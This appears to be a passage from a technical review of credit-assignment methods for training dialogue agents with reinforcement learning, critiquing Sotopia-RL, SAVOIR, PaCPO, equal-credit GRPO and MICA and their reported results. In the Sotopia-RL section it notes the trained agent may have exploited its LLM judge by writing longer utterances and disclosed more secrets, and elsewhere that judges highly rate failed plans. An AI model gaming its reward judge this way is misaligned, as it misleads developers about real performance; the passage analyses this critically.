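
So in these tasks the outcome did add information beyond the language model's own judgment. But simulated tasks provide exact returns and as many episodes as the agent needs, whereas LLM-GELI's reward model learned from only 360 rated conversations.

LaRe suggests a way to see what the rating contributes in dialogue. o3-mini could score each reply for qualities such as relevance, warmth and accuracy without seeing the rating, and a regression on the session ratings could then set the weight of each quality. A few hundred ratings may be enough to estimate three weights, although they are far too few to identify good replies from scratch. If the fitted weights predicted new ratings no better than equal weights, the developer would know that the ratings had added little. MILABOT's linear model was a crude version of this, and its features explained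 only 3% of the variation in ratings, so success would depend on a modern language model measuring qualities that predict ratings better.

### CALM

In *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024) examined how well language models can credit single steps without knowing the outcome. Their method, CALM, has a language model break a task into subgoals and reward every step that achieves one. They tested it on a small game in which the player has to pick up a key and unlock a door. They drew 256 single moves from random play, 171 of which achieved one of these subgoals, and compared the models' answers with a person's.

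When the prompt named the two subgoals and showed the full screen, Llama-3-70B recognised only 85 of the 171 successful moves and wrongly credited 3 of the 85 unsuccessful ones. When it had to generate the subgoals itself, it recognised 165 of the successful moves but also credited 66 of the unsuccessful ones. Some of those 66 may have achieved sensible subgoals that weren't on the person's list, such as reaching the key.

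Pignatelli and colleagues conclude that the models can be effective at assigning credit, citing F1 scores such as 0.82 on this second test. F1 combines the share of successful moves that a model finds with the share of its credits that are correct. But a program that credited every move would score 0.80, because two thirds of the moves in the test were successful. Llama-3-70B judged 72% of the moves correctly, and the program would get 67% right. The models were small enough to run on one graphics card in 2024, and current models would probably do better. The researchers didn't train an agent on the credits, so it is unknown how much harm the false ones would do.

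A reward model trained on such generous scores would have trouble distinguishing turns that make progress from turns that only show activity. Making the scores add up to a person's rating would limit the total for a session, but would not identify which turns deserved lower scores.

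## Simulated social agents and the division of episode scores

Sotopia-RL (2025), SAVOIR (2026) and PaCPO (2026) train agents to negotiate, persuade and make plans. All three turn one score per conversation into rewards for single turns. That score comes from an LLM judge in Sotopia-RL and SAVOIR and mostly from a program in PaCPO, not from a person. The agents also practise with other language models instead of people.

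These experiments therefore can't show that dividing a person's rating improves an agent, but they test the division under favourable conditions. With a simulator, a developer can produce thousands of scored conversations, restart one from any point to see how else it might have ended, and train the same agent with and without the division. If careful credit assignment brings no clear gain even then, there is less reason to expect one from a few hundred noisy human ratings.

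### SOTOPIA

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) introduced the role-play environment on which this work builds. Each task has a scenario and two characters, each with a private goal. A tenant might want to keep a dog, while her landlord wants to protect his new carpet. Two language models play the characters until one of them leaves or they reach a turn limit. According to *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), there are 450 tasks, and the 70 with more complex conflicts between the goals form a subset called SOTOPIA-hard.

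An LLM judge reads the finished conversation and scores each character on seven dimensions. Goal completion, believability and knowledge gained are scored from 0 to 10, relationship and material benefits from −5 to 5, and secrets and social rules from −10 (a serious breach) to 0. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) reports that the original study found GPT-4 could stand in for human judges. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) then used GPT-4's scores to train agents.

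### Sotopia-RL

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to rate how much each utterance mattered, and they multiply each rating by the score for the whole conversation.

1. Let GPT-4o play both characters in 100 scenarios, and have an LLM judge give each character a goal score, G.
2. Show GPT-4o the complete conversation and have it rate the importance of each of a character's utterances, from 0 for no impact to 3 for a significant one. Rescale this to a number α_t between 0 and 1.
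3. Give utterance t the reward r_t = G · α_t.
4. Do the same for relationship and knowledge, rescale all three sets of rewards to run from 0 to 1, and average them.
5. Train a reward model to predict the averages from the utterance and the conversation before it.
6. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, then train it with GRPO on the reward model's scores.

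The last step is single-turn optimisation, in which GRPO compares 16 replies to the same context.

Yu and colleagues compare this "direct" attribution with three others. Suppose the tenant asks the landlord what worries him, offers a larger deposit and proposes a trial month. The judge gives her a score of 8, and GPT-4o rates the importance of these three utterances as 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

| Attribution | Asks about worries | Offers deposit | Proposes trial | Sum |
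|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: the whole score each time | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Singular: all to the most critical utterance | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Scaled: shares in proportion to importance | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| Direct: score times importance | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8 | 16 |

The paper's main text defines uniform attribution as broadcasting, which gives every utterance the full episode score, G. The appendix defines it as an equal share of that score for each utterance, G/T, which would be 2.7 in this example. It isn't clear which version the researchers trained.

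Direct rewards don't add up to the score, so they are not strictly a redistribution, but single-turn optimisation doesn't need them to. A bigger weakness is that the formula cannot penalise an utterance. If the tenant insulted the landlord and ended with a score of 2, the insult would get a reward between 0 and 2. GPT-4o is prompted to rate how critical each utterance was, not how good it was, so a decisive blunder could get a higher reward than harmless small talk. However, the prompt also includes instructions to give ineffective utterances low scores.

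The rescaling in step 4 may also remove the episode score altogether. It subtracts the lowest reward and divides by the range. If the researchers do this within each conversation, then

(G·α_t − G·α_min) / (G·α_max − G·α_min) = (α_t − α_min) / (α_max − α_min),

and G cancels out. The tenant's rewards for the goal would be 0, 0.5 and 1 whether the judge gave her an 8 or a 2. If the lowest and highest rewards come from the whole dataset, G still counts. The paper does not specify which it is, and the answer decides whether the final agent learned from episode scores at all or only from GPT-4o's opinion of each utterance.

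### Training with and without attribution

The Sotopia-RL agent reached a goal score of 7.17 on SOTOPIA-hard with GPT-4o as its partner, slightly above GPT-4o's own 6.97. To compare rewards, the researchers instead used the model trained only to imitate GPT-4o as the partner. They also tested the reward models without reinforcement learning, by using each one to select the best of several replies from the imitation model.

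| Reward | Goal score after training | Goal score when picking replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 6.76 |
| Uniform, goal | 5.61 | 6.79 |
| Singular, goal | 6.64 | 7.07 |
| Scaled, goal | 6.74 | 7.20 |
| Direct, goal | 7.21 | 6.97 |
| Direct, goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 6.85 |

The agent trained on the undivided score did more than a point worse than the agent with no reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that uniform labels give every turn in a conversation the same score, so the reward model learns little about which of 16 replies to the same message is best. GRPO ordinarily rescales the reward differences within each group of replies, so it could amplify noise. Normalisation may have done the same when the GELI researchers trained on ratings alone. In the second column, picking replies with the uniform reward model did no better than using no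 reward model, which supports this explanation.

The case for the direct formula is less secure, because the two columns rank the rewards differently. Scaled attribution was the best at picking replies but did not help in training. The reward used to train the final agent gave the best training results but barely helped in picking replies. Training and picking use a reward model differently, and training can change an agent much more, but the results are also sensitive to details. Giving any one of the three dimensions double weight lowered the trained agent's goal score from 7.81 to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered it to 6.30. The drop from double weight is about as large as direct attribution's advantage over imitation, which was 0.45. Yu and colleagues' significance tests compare test conversations, not repeated training runs.

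When GPT-4o rated each utterance from the preceding conversation alone, the trained agent scored 6.69, about the same as imitation. The agent scored 7.81 when GPT-4o rated utterances using the complete conversation, so knowing what happened later seems to help assign credit. However, the labels made with hindsight also include the episode score, and the researchers did not train an agent on importance ratings without it. As with LLM-GELI, we can't tell how much the episode score added to what the language model inferred from the transcript.

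Four people checked the labels on 20 conversations. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.64 to 0.77, while theirs correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.93. Most dialogue studies offer weaker evidence about turn rewards, but agreement about which utterances mattered doesn't establish that those utterances caused the outcome.

### Other judges and other partners

Human judges saw about half the improvement that GPT-4o did. They scored 28 conversations for each agent without knowing which agent was which. GPT-4o's average goal score rose from 6.84 for *SOTOPIA-π* to 7.21 for direct attribution of the goal score and 7.81 for the full method. The human averages were 5.41, 5.80 and 5.89. Adding relationship and knowledge raised GPT-4o's average by 0.60 points but the human average by only 0.09. The researchers also collected human scores for the imitating model but left them out of their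 table, so readers can't compare human scores for the agent before and after reinforcement learning.

Yu and colleagues cite the agent's favorable evaluations from four other language models as evidence that it did not exploit its judge, but language models can share biases toward the same features. The final agent's utterances averaged 77 words, compared with 37 for the imitating model, and its conversations lasted about 20 turns instead of 14. Yu and colleagues take the longer utterances as a sign of richer contributions, but language models may simply score longer utterances higher. The agent also gave away more secrets, and its score on that dimension across all tasks fell from −0.09 before reinforcement learning to −0.61 after.

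Attribution on its own helps little when the agent's partner changes. The agent trained on direct goal rewards was tested with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B as partners. It scored higher than the imitating model with two of them, by 0.66 and 0.07, and lower with the other two, by 0.43 and 0.08, for an average gain of about 0.06. The agent trained on rewards for all three dimensions scored higher than the imitating model with every partner, by 0.70 on average.

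Other groups have since retested the full method, again with LLM judges. *SocialRL* (2026) reports goal scores on SOTOPIA-hard for agents built on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Partner | Imitation | Sotopia-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.17 ± 0.32 | 6.92 ± 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.94 ± 0.44 | 4.68 ± 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.49 ± 0.28 | 4.43 ± 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.11 ± 0.37 | 4.34 ± 0.33 |

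The margins are standard deviations across repeated tests. Sotopia-RL's advantage is large with the weakest partner but disappears with the stronger ones, as one would expect if the agent had learned moves that work mainly on a model like itself. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) found a smaller gain across all 450 tasks, from 4.33 before training to 4.79 with Sotopia-RL, and the agent used 3.7 times as many tokens.

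### SAVOIR and the Shapley value

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, object that Sotopia-RL leaves the division to a language model's intuition. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. It requires a number v(S) for every subset S of the group, which is what the members of S would achieve by themselves. With n members, member i receives

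φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets without i. This is the average amount that i adds when the members join one at a time, over every possible order of joining.

In SAVOIR, the members are the agent's utterances, and v(S) is the expected score of a conversation that contains only the utterances in S. Suppose these are the values for the tenant, with A for her question about the landlord's worries, B for the deposit and C for the trial month:

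| Utterances present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score, v | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

The offer of a deposit adds 1.2 when it comes first but only 0.6 when the other two utterances are already there. The six orders give these contributions:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
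| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The six numbers in the column for B match those in Feng and colleagues' worked example. The three Shapley values add up to 2.2, the difference between the score with all utterances and the score with none. The rule also gives equal credit to utterances that contribute equally, and no credit to an utterance that never changes the score.

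To estimate v(S), SAVOIR simulates conversations:

1. Take a finished conversation and choose a subset of the agent's utterances.
2. Delete the agent's other utterances, together with the partner's replies to them.
3. Let two language models continue from what is left until the conversation ends, and have an LLM judge score the result. Do this twice and average the scores, with weights of 0.5 for the goal, 0.3 for relationship and 0.2 for knowledge.
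4. Repeat for other subsets, and estimate the Shapley values from the averages.
5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 10, then train a reward model and an agent with GRPO.

A conversation with eight agent utterances has 256 subsets, so the researchers sample 98 of them, which requires 196 simulated endings. They then fit

v(S) ≈ v(none) + the sum of φ_i over the utterances in S,

giving more weight to very small and very large subsets. This is additive decomposition again, applied to many versions of one conversation instead of many different conversations. It removes the ambiguity between a greeting and a farewell, because some versions have one without the other.

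It also means that every v comes from new simulations, including the one for the complete conversation, so SAVOIR does not divide a score that anybody gave. A real landlord's rating of the conversation would be evidence about only one of the eight entries in the table of scores, and the developer would still need a simulated landlord for the other seven.

The rescaling in step 5 then removes the guarantee that the values add up to the total gain. In another of the paper's examples, four utterances have Shapley values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the gain of 3 points. After rescaling, they become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The best utterance gets a 10 and the worst a 0 even if the conversation as a whole achieved nothing.

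### Removing an utterance from a conversation

The Shapley value makes sense for a group whose members can join in any order, which utterances can't do. Suppose the landlord answered the proposal of a trial month with "Fine, with that deposit you mentioned." If SAVOIR deletes the offer of the deposit and his reply to it, this later sentence stays in the transcript and refers to an offer that nobody made. The models then have to continue an incoherent conversation, and v partly measures how well they do that. An offer that later turns keep mentioning could look valuable just because deleting it leaves those turns referring to something missing.

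*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier work such as *SCAR* (2025), which uses Shapley values to divide the reward for one answer among its parts. Swapping two sentences usually changes what a text means, so a rule that ignores order does not suit text. The problem is worse in a conversation, where another speaker has responded to each part.

A developer could instead delete everything after the point of change. To judge the offer of a deposit, the models would restart the conversation just after the tenant's question, once with the offer and once with another reply, and play both versions to the end. All the transcripts would be coherent. This measures the change in expected rating, A_t in the earlier notation, which is what matters when the agent chooses a reply. An agent that has already asked about the landlord's worries needs to know what the deposit adds after that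 question. Only the first row of the table of orders describes that situation, because the other five describe conversations with missing turns. So single-turn optimisation does not need the fairness that is the Shapley value's main attraction.

Feng and colleagues have some evidence that people find the resulting credit sensible. Five annotators compared the reward models' scores for utterances in 14 hard scenarios. They judged SAVOIR's credit fairer in 67% of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's in 16%. They also rated how strategic the agents' replies were on a scale from 1 to 5, and SAVOIR averaged 4.06 to Sotopia-RL's 3.41.

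### SAVOIR's gains over Sotopia-RL

The goal scores, which come from GPT-4o, are also higher for SAVOIR in all four settings.

| Setting | Sotopia-RL | SAVOIR |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, all tasks | 7.80 | 8.43 |
| Self-play, hard tasks | 7.81 | 7.93 |
| GPT-4o as partner, all tasks | 8.31 | 8.42 |
| GPT-4o as partner, hard tasks | 6.68 | 7.18 |

The two large gains depend on doubtful baselines. Yu and colleagues had reported a score of 7.17 for Sotopia-RL with GPT-4o on the hard tasks, and using that score would reduce SAVOIR's lead from 0.50 to 0.01. Feng and colleagues say they retrained Sotopia-RL with the official code on the same limited hardware as their own agent. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it also means a difference in hardware or luck can move the score by as much as the claimed improvement.

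The 7.80 and the seven-dimension average printed beside it, 3.55, exactly match the numbers that Yu and colleagues published for the imitating model. Their Sotopia-RL agent scored 8.57 on all tasks when it talked to that model, higher than SAVOIR's 8.43. Feng and colleagues may have copied the wrong row, or the match may be a coincidence. The remaining gains, 0.11 and 0.12, are smaller than the variation between repeated tests in *SocialRL*.

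In an ablation on the hard tasks, the score was 6.89 with simulated futures alone, 6.96 with Shapley values alone and 7.18 with both. Feng and colleagues conclude that both parts contribute. But for the version without simulated futures, they define v(S) as the final score of the original conversation, which is the same for every subset. Under that definition, no utterance changes the score, so every Shapley value is zero. Presumably the judge scored the shortened transcripts instead, but the paper does not describe this.

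### High ratings for plans that fail

Sotopia-RL and SAVOIR both rely on the judge's goal score. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often such a score accompanies a workable plan. Its benchmark, HICO-Bench, has 180 scenarios in which two characters must agree on something specific, such as a meeting time, a split of a repair bill or a number of apple crates.

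Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, chosen so that no plan is right in both. In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client presentation. She can attend in the first version and only wants him to review a slide, but in the second she can't attend, so he has to present. Only Maya knows which version is true, and an agent that makes the same offer in both must fail at least once.

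After the conversation, each character independently writes down the agreed plan in a fixed format. A program checks feasibility, which Kang and colleagues define as whether the two records match and satisfy both characters' private conditions. An LLM judge checks integrity, or whether the conversation supports the records. The judge fails a conversation if the characters invent facts or authority, repeat themselves without making progress, write a record that contradicts what they said, or include formatting text in their dialogue. A verified success must pass both checks.

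Thirteen language models each attempted 240 tasks, always with Qwen3-8B as the partner. The judge gave 2,806 conversations at least 8 out of 10 for goal completion, but 1,010 of these (36%) were not verified successes. Among these conversations, the unverified share ranged from 17% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 70% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but succeeded on 52% of tasks, compared with 83% for Gemini.

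The 36% depends partly on how strict the integrity judge is. When another model, Kimi-K3, rejudged 240 conversations, it passed 40% of them, compared with 30% for the original judge. In a small human review, annotators agreed with the original judge's integrity decisions 82% of the time. But the program alone identifies many of the failures, regardless of the integrity judge. Across all 3,120 conversations, 899 ended without a feasible plan. Only 314 conversations lacked a goal score of 8 or more, so at least 585 of the infeasible ones were highly rated, or 21% of all highly rated conversations.

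This finding concerns an LLM judge, but people's session ratings could have a similar flaw. A user who rates a conversation as soon as it ends hasn't yet tried the plan. If Leo reassures Maya warmly but misunderstands what she needs, she might well give him a 5 that evening and think it too high the next morning.

### PaCPO

Kang and colleagues also used the paired scenarios to train an agent. Their method, Paired-Credit Policy Optimization (PaCPO), starts from a reward at the end of the conversation (0.8 for a feasible plan plus 0.2 for integrity) and moves some of it to earlier turns.

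1. Let the agent play the same character in both versions of a scenario.
2. After each of its turns, ask the agent which plan it would write down if the conversation ended there. Keep this tentative plan out of the conversation.
3. Have the program check the tentative plan from each version against the conditions of both.
4. Set the potential, Φ, to 0.25 if the plan fits its own version. Once the deciding fact is known in both conversations, add 0.10 if the plan from the other version would not fit, and subtract 0.10 if only that other plan fits.
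5. Reward each turn with the change in Φ. Set Φ to zero at the start and end, so that the changes cancel and the total stays the same.
6. Train the agent with PPO on the redistributed rewards.

Suppose Leo asks Maya whether she can attend, makes a suitable offer after she answers, and then writes a correct record. Before she answers, he tentatively plans in both versions for her to present.

| | Asks | Makes the offer | Writes the record | Sum |
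|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya can attend: potential | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | |
| Maya can attend: reward | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Maya can't attend: potential | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | |
| Maya can't attend: reward | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |

If Maya can't attend, Leo's question earns nothing, even though it made the right offer possible. Leo states his tentative plan right after his own turn, before Maya replies, so the benefit of her answer goes to his next turn. PaCPO can still teach the agent to ask because it optimises over the whole session.

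The tentative plans are an attractive source of turn-level evidence because a program can check them, while smiles and an LLM's opinions have no comparable test. But the method needs a task with a definite correct outcome and a second version of the same situation. A developer who has only a user's rating of 4 out of 5 has neither, and can't check an agent's estimate, halfway through the conversation, of the rating it has earned so far.

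### Eight tasks out of 240

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with each method on 384 conversations and tested it on 240 tasks (60 new scenarios, each in both versions and both roles). They also ran a shuffled-credit control.

| Training | Feasible | Integrity | Verified success | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% | 49 |
| PPO, reward at the end | 50.0% | 33.8% | 25.0% | 60 |
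| GRPO, reward at the end | 52.9% | 31.3% | 26.3% | 63 |
| PaCPO, credit moved to random turns | 50.4% | 32.9% | 26.3% | 63 |
| PaCPO | 52.9% | 35.4% | 28.3% | 68 |

PaCPO solved 8 more tasks than PPO and 5 more than GRPO, leads of 3.3 and 2.1 percentage points. PPO is the cleaner comparison because it trained on the same 96 scenarios as PaCPO, whereas GRPO's 384 conversations covered only 48. Kang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results. If we treat the tasks as independent, each lead has a margin of error of about 8 points. Comparing the agents task by task could narrow that margin, but only if they nearly always succeeded and failed on the same tasks. For example, the lead over PPO would be statistically significant if PaCPO alone solved ten tasks and PPO alone solved two, but not if those counts were twelve and four.

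The main table also reflects one training run per method and one set of test conversations. The researchers repeated the test three times, without new training runs, in self-play, where the agent talks to a copy of itself. Verified success averaged 21.9% without training, 27.2% with PPO and 28.3% with PaCPO, with standard deviations of about 2 points. Training on verified outcomes evidently helped, but PaCPO's further gain over PPO was 1.1 points, or fewer than three tasks in 240.

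PaCPO also came first on two other kinds of task, again narrowly. On hotel and restaurant recommendations, it succeeded in 125 of 154 dialogues, compared with 124 for PPO and 123 for the untrained model. In negotiations over camping supplies, it reached agreement in 55 of 86 dialogues, compared with 52 for PPO and 31 for the untrained model.

The shuffled-credit control is the comparison that the GELI studies lacked. With the credit moved to random turns, the agent succeeded on 5 fewer tasks. A drop is what we would expect if the placement of credit matters, but this one is too small to distinguish from chance. The gains also don't quite match the mechanism. PaCPO's turn rewards depend only on whether the tentative plans are feasible, yet PaCPO and GRPO produced the same share of feasible plans. PaCPO's lead over GRPO came from integrity, which the turn rewards do not measure. Half of its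 lead over PPO came from one of the six kinds of scenario, agreeing on a quantity, where PaCPO succeeded on 21 of 40 tasks and PPO on 17. The two agents reached a feasible plan equally often in that scenario as well.

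## Equal credit and whole-session training as alternatives

PaCPO moved reward to particular turns but solved only 5 more of 240 tasks than GRPO, which gives every turn of a session the same credit. If equal credit does nearly as well, a developer may not need to divide the rating among turns.

### How GRPO gives equal credit

With GRPO, the agent completes several sessions that begin with the same request. If session i gets the rating R_i, its relative score is

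A_i = (R_i − the group's average rating) / the group's standard deviation.

GRPO gives every turn in session i the advantage A_i, then updates the policy with a clipped objective like PPO's. It needs no value function because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to exchange hiking boots for a larger size, and the agent handles the request in four separate sessions. The session ratings average 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

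| Session | Rating | Advantage of every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the order and exchanges the boots | 5 | +1.00 |
| The same, but asks for the order number twice | 4 | +0.33 |
| The same, after a long explanation of the rules | 4 | +0.33 |
| Finds the order but sends the wrong boots | 1 | −1.67 |

In the fourth session, looking up the order counts as a mistake, although it was the right thing to do. But the agent also looked up the order in the other three sessions and earned credit for it. Over many groups, such undeserved credit and blame tend to cancel out.

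Equal credit is right on average because, as with broadcasting, the scores a reply receives average out to its expected final rating. Apart from the rescaling within each group, training on whole-session scores therefore moves the policy in the same average direction as training on exact changes in the expected rating. Dividing the rating well among the replies only removes noise, though long sessions have a lot of it. A poor division may also remove noise, but it moves the policy in the wrong direction, and more data won't correct that.

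GRPO can use the ratings directly, so it doesn't need a turn-level reward model. In the GELI study, training Llama-2 with such a model, learned from ratings alone, made it worse. But GRPO needs several sessions that start the same way, and a real customer exchanges the boots only once. Researchers therefore use simulated users or tasks that a program can repeat. The agent also learns nothing from a group of sessions that all get the same rating.

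### Five versions trained on the same sessions

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared equal credit with rewards for individual turns. The agent, Qwen3-14B, served simulated customers of an online shop by looking up and changing records in a database. A program compared the final database with the correct one and scored the agent by the share of necessary changes it had made.

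In each of five runs, the researchers collected one batch of sessions and trained every version of the agent on it. They stopped after a single policy update, because after that each version would have collected different sessions. The versions differed only in the outcome score and in how they distributed the resulting advantage. In the boot exchange, a session with an advantage of 1 might be credited like this:

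| Credit | Finds customer | Finds order | Finds larger boots | Exchanges them | Says goodbye | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Progress turns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random turns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The method in the second row rewards each turn according to how much it improved the database. The researchers then measured the average share of correct changes on 19 new tasks.

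| Training | Correct changes | Difference from equal credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | −0.041 |
| Equal credit | 0.563 | 0 |
| Credit on progress turns | 0.510 | −0.053 |
| Credit on random turns (four runs) | 0.513 | −0.052 |
| Equal credit, outcome scored only 0 or 1 | 0.484 | −0.079 |

Credit on progress turns did worse than equal credit in all five runs, but the gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.134. With only five runs, the average gap of 0.053 has a margin of error of about 0.065. The share of fully completed tasks was also lower, at 34.0% compared with 40.3% for equal credit.

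The last row matters for the design of rating scales. With a success-or-failure score, all attempts at a hard task often fail, and the group then has no differences to learn from. On average, only 65% of the groups were usable, compared with 90% when the program gave partial credit. A score with three levels worked almost as well as the continuous one, reaching 0.560. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down may lose information that even a three-point rating would keep, although people use such scales less consistently than a program does.

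### The shuffled-credit control

The version that rewards random turns is a shuffled-credit control, like the one in the PaCPO study. It keeps the number and size of the rewards the same, so it should do worse than the version that rewards progress turns if those are the right turns to reward.

Placing credit on progress turns did not beat placing it at random in this first test, but the test was too small to settle the question. On the four runs that included both versions, random placement was better by 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.10. Placing credit on progress turns could therefore still be better by as much as 0.07, which is more than the whole gap to equal credit.

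A second test used BFCL, a set of tool-use tasks with fixed user messages and a program that checks the result after every turn. Over eight runs with Qwen3-8B, placing credit on progress turns lowered the success rate by 3.6 percentage points compared with equal credit, and placing it on random turns lowered it by 3.4 points. The 0.2-point difference is within the margin of about 3 points, so there is again no evidence that choosing progress turns over random ones helped.

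Zhou and colleagues explain these results by coverage, since a reward on any single turn leaves most of the chain of steps needed for success without credit. In the shop, success took five to eight tool calls, but in 98% of sessions all the visible progress came from one turn, when the agent changed the database. Looking up a customer or an order doesn't change the database, so it earned no credit, even though the agent needed these lookups. In a sample of successful sessions, 72 of the 76 identifiers the agent needed for the final changes were missing from the customer's instructions.

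In an artificial task with 12 turns, the researchers varied the share of necessary steps that a checker could verify. Concentrating credit on the verified steps outperformed equal credit only when that share reached about 80%. They did not reproduce this reversal with a real language model. When they supplied the missing information about which lookups were correct, concentrating credit still did no better than equal credit, so the checker's failure to verify every necessary step may not be the only cause of the method's weakness.

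The experiment also resembles the earlier example of asking first or advising first. Each turn gets credit only for its own progress, which is single-turn optimisation, so a lookup gets none because it makes no progress itself. In a further test with five runs, the researchers credited each turn with all the progress from that point onwards. This version had the highest average of the eight they compared and beat credit on progress turns alone by 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 8.7. The progress signal was apparently useful once earlier turns also got credit for later progress.

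### Whether unequal totals explain the gap

In the boot exchange, equal credit totals 5 points and the other two versions total 1 each, so its advantage could come from the larger total. But Zhou and colleagues capped the size of each update, and in the main test equal credit and credit on progress turns moved the policy about equally far. They also ran a more direct test on the BFCL tasks with ToolACE-2-8B, a model from the Llama family. This test included an equal-shares version, which gives each of n turns A_i/n so that the total matches the concentrated versions. The table gives differences in success rate over 20 runs, in percentage points.

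| Same total credit, given to | Compared with equal shares | Compared with equal credit |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | −4.8 | −8.1 |
| About three turns with visible progress | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| About three random turns | −0.3 | −3.6 |
| All five or six tool calls | +1.0 | −2.3 |
| All turns (equal shares) | 0 | −3.3 |

The difference in total reward explains part of the gap. Switching from equal credit to equal shares lowered performance by 3.3 points without changing which turns were rewarded. The version with three progress turns trailed equal credit by 5.0 points, so the total leaves only 1.7 points unexplained, which could be chance. Doubling that version's learning rate also cut its deficit from 5.0 to 2.4 points. But rewarding a single turn did 4.8 points worse than equal shares, which is well beyond chance, so extreme concentration is harmful even when the totals match.

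Capping the updates doesn't rule out that the total affected the original 0.053, because the ToolACE runs had the same cap. One possible reason is that equal shares give each turn of a long session less weight than each turn of a short one, which also changes the balance between sessions.

These results suggest that putting a whole session's credit on one or two decisive replies is risky. They are less relevant to human-rated dialogue, where turn rewards may cover much of the session. GELI labelled about 40% of turns as happy, and LLM-GELI used o3-mini to score every turn. The test found no loss when the same total credit covered all tool calls.

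The conditions also favoured equal credit, because a program scored the outcome exactly and a successful session needed only a handful of steps. Equal credit would be far noisier in a half-hour conversation rated by a tired or generous person, so a sensible division of credit would have more room to improve on it. One policy update also does not show which method would have produced the better agent after full training.

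### MICA

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, report much larger gains from turn-level credit. They trained agents to give emotional support to a simulated user. After every reply, an LLM judge estimated how far the user's needs remained from being met, in three respects: being understood, being comforted and being encouraged to act. The distance d combines the three, and each reply earns the reduction it achieves:

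r_t = d_{t−1} − d_t.

If the distance goes from 10 to 9, 7, 7.5 and 4, the four replies receive rewards of 1, 2, −0.5 and 3.5, which add up to the total reduction of 6. These rewards have the same form as potential-based shaping, but here they are the entire reward instead of an addition to one. MICA therefore starts from judgments of single replies and adds them up to get the session's score, instead of dividing a session rating among the replies.

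The agent holds four sessions for each scenario, and MICA calculates two advantages for every reply. One compares the reply's reward with all the other rewards in the four sessions. The other adds up the rewards from that reply onwards and compares the sum with the sums at the same turn in the other sessions. MICA averages the two, so a reply gets credit both for its immediate effect and for what follows.

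For GRPO, the researchers added up the same rewards across each session and gave every turn that session's relative total. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether keeping the turn scores separate helps. This table gives scores on EMPA, a benchmark of 30 emotional-support cases.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Immediate rewards only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
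| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

The gains over GRPO range from 8 to 30 points, with standard deviations below 2 points over three seeds. In the immediate-reward column, REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE, compared each reward with all the others in the training batch.

In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 38.5 to 18.2 when the researchers based the reward on the remaining distance instead of the reduction in distance. This happened because a good reply to a distressed user then earned a lower reward than a poor reply to a contented one.

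The evidence for mixing the two advantages is weaker. On Qwen2.5-7B, the mixture passed 8.7 of the 30 cases, compared with 6.0 for immediate rewards alone and 6.7 when later rewards were included. In a separate comparison with five trials per setting, the averages were 9.0, 8.0 and 8.4, respectively, so the mixture led the next-best setting by less than one case instead of about two.

Language models played both the user and the judge in training and in the EMPA test, and no person talked to these agents. The training environment also used EMPA's scales. Training with a different judge changed the scores by less than 3 points, but related models may all reward the same style. On two benchmarks outside this environment, MICA's lead over GRPO was only about 1 to 3 points.

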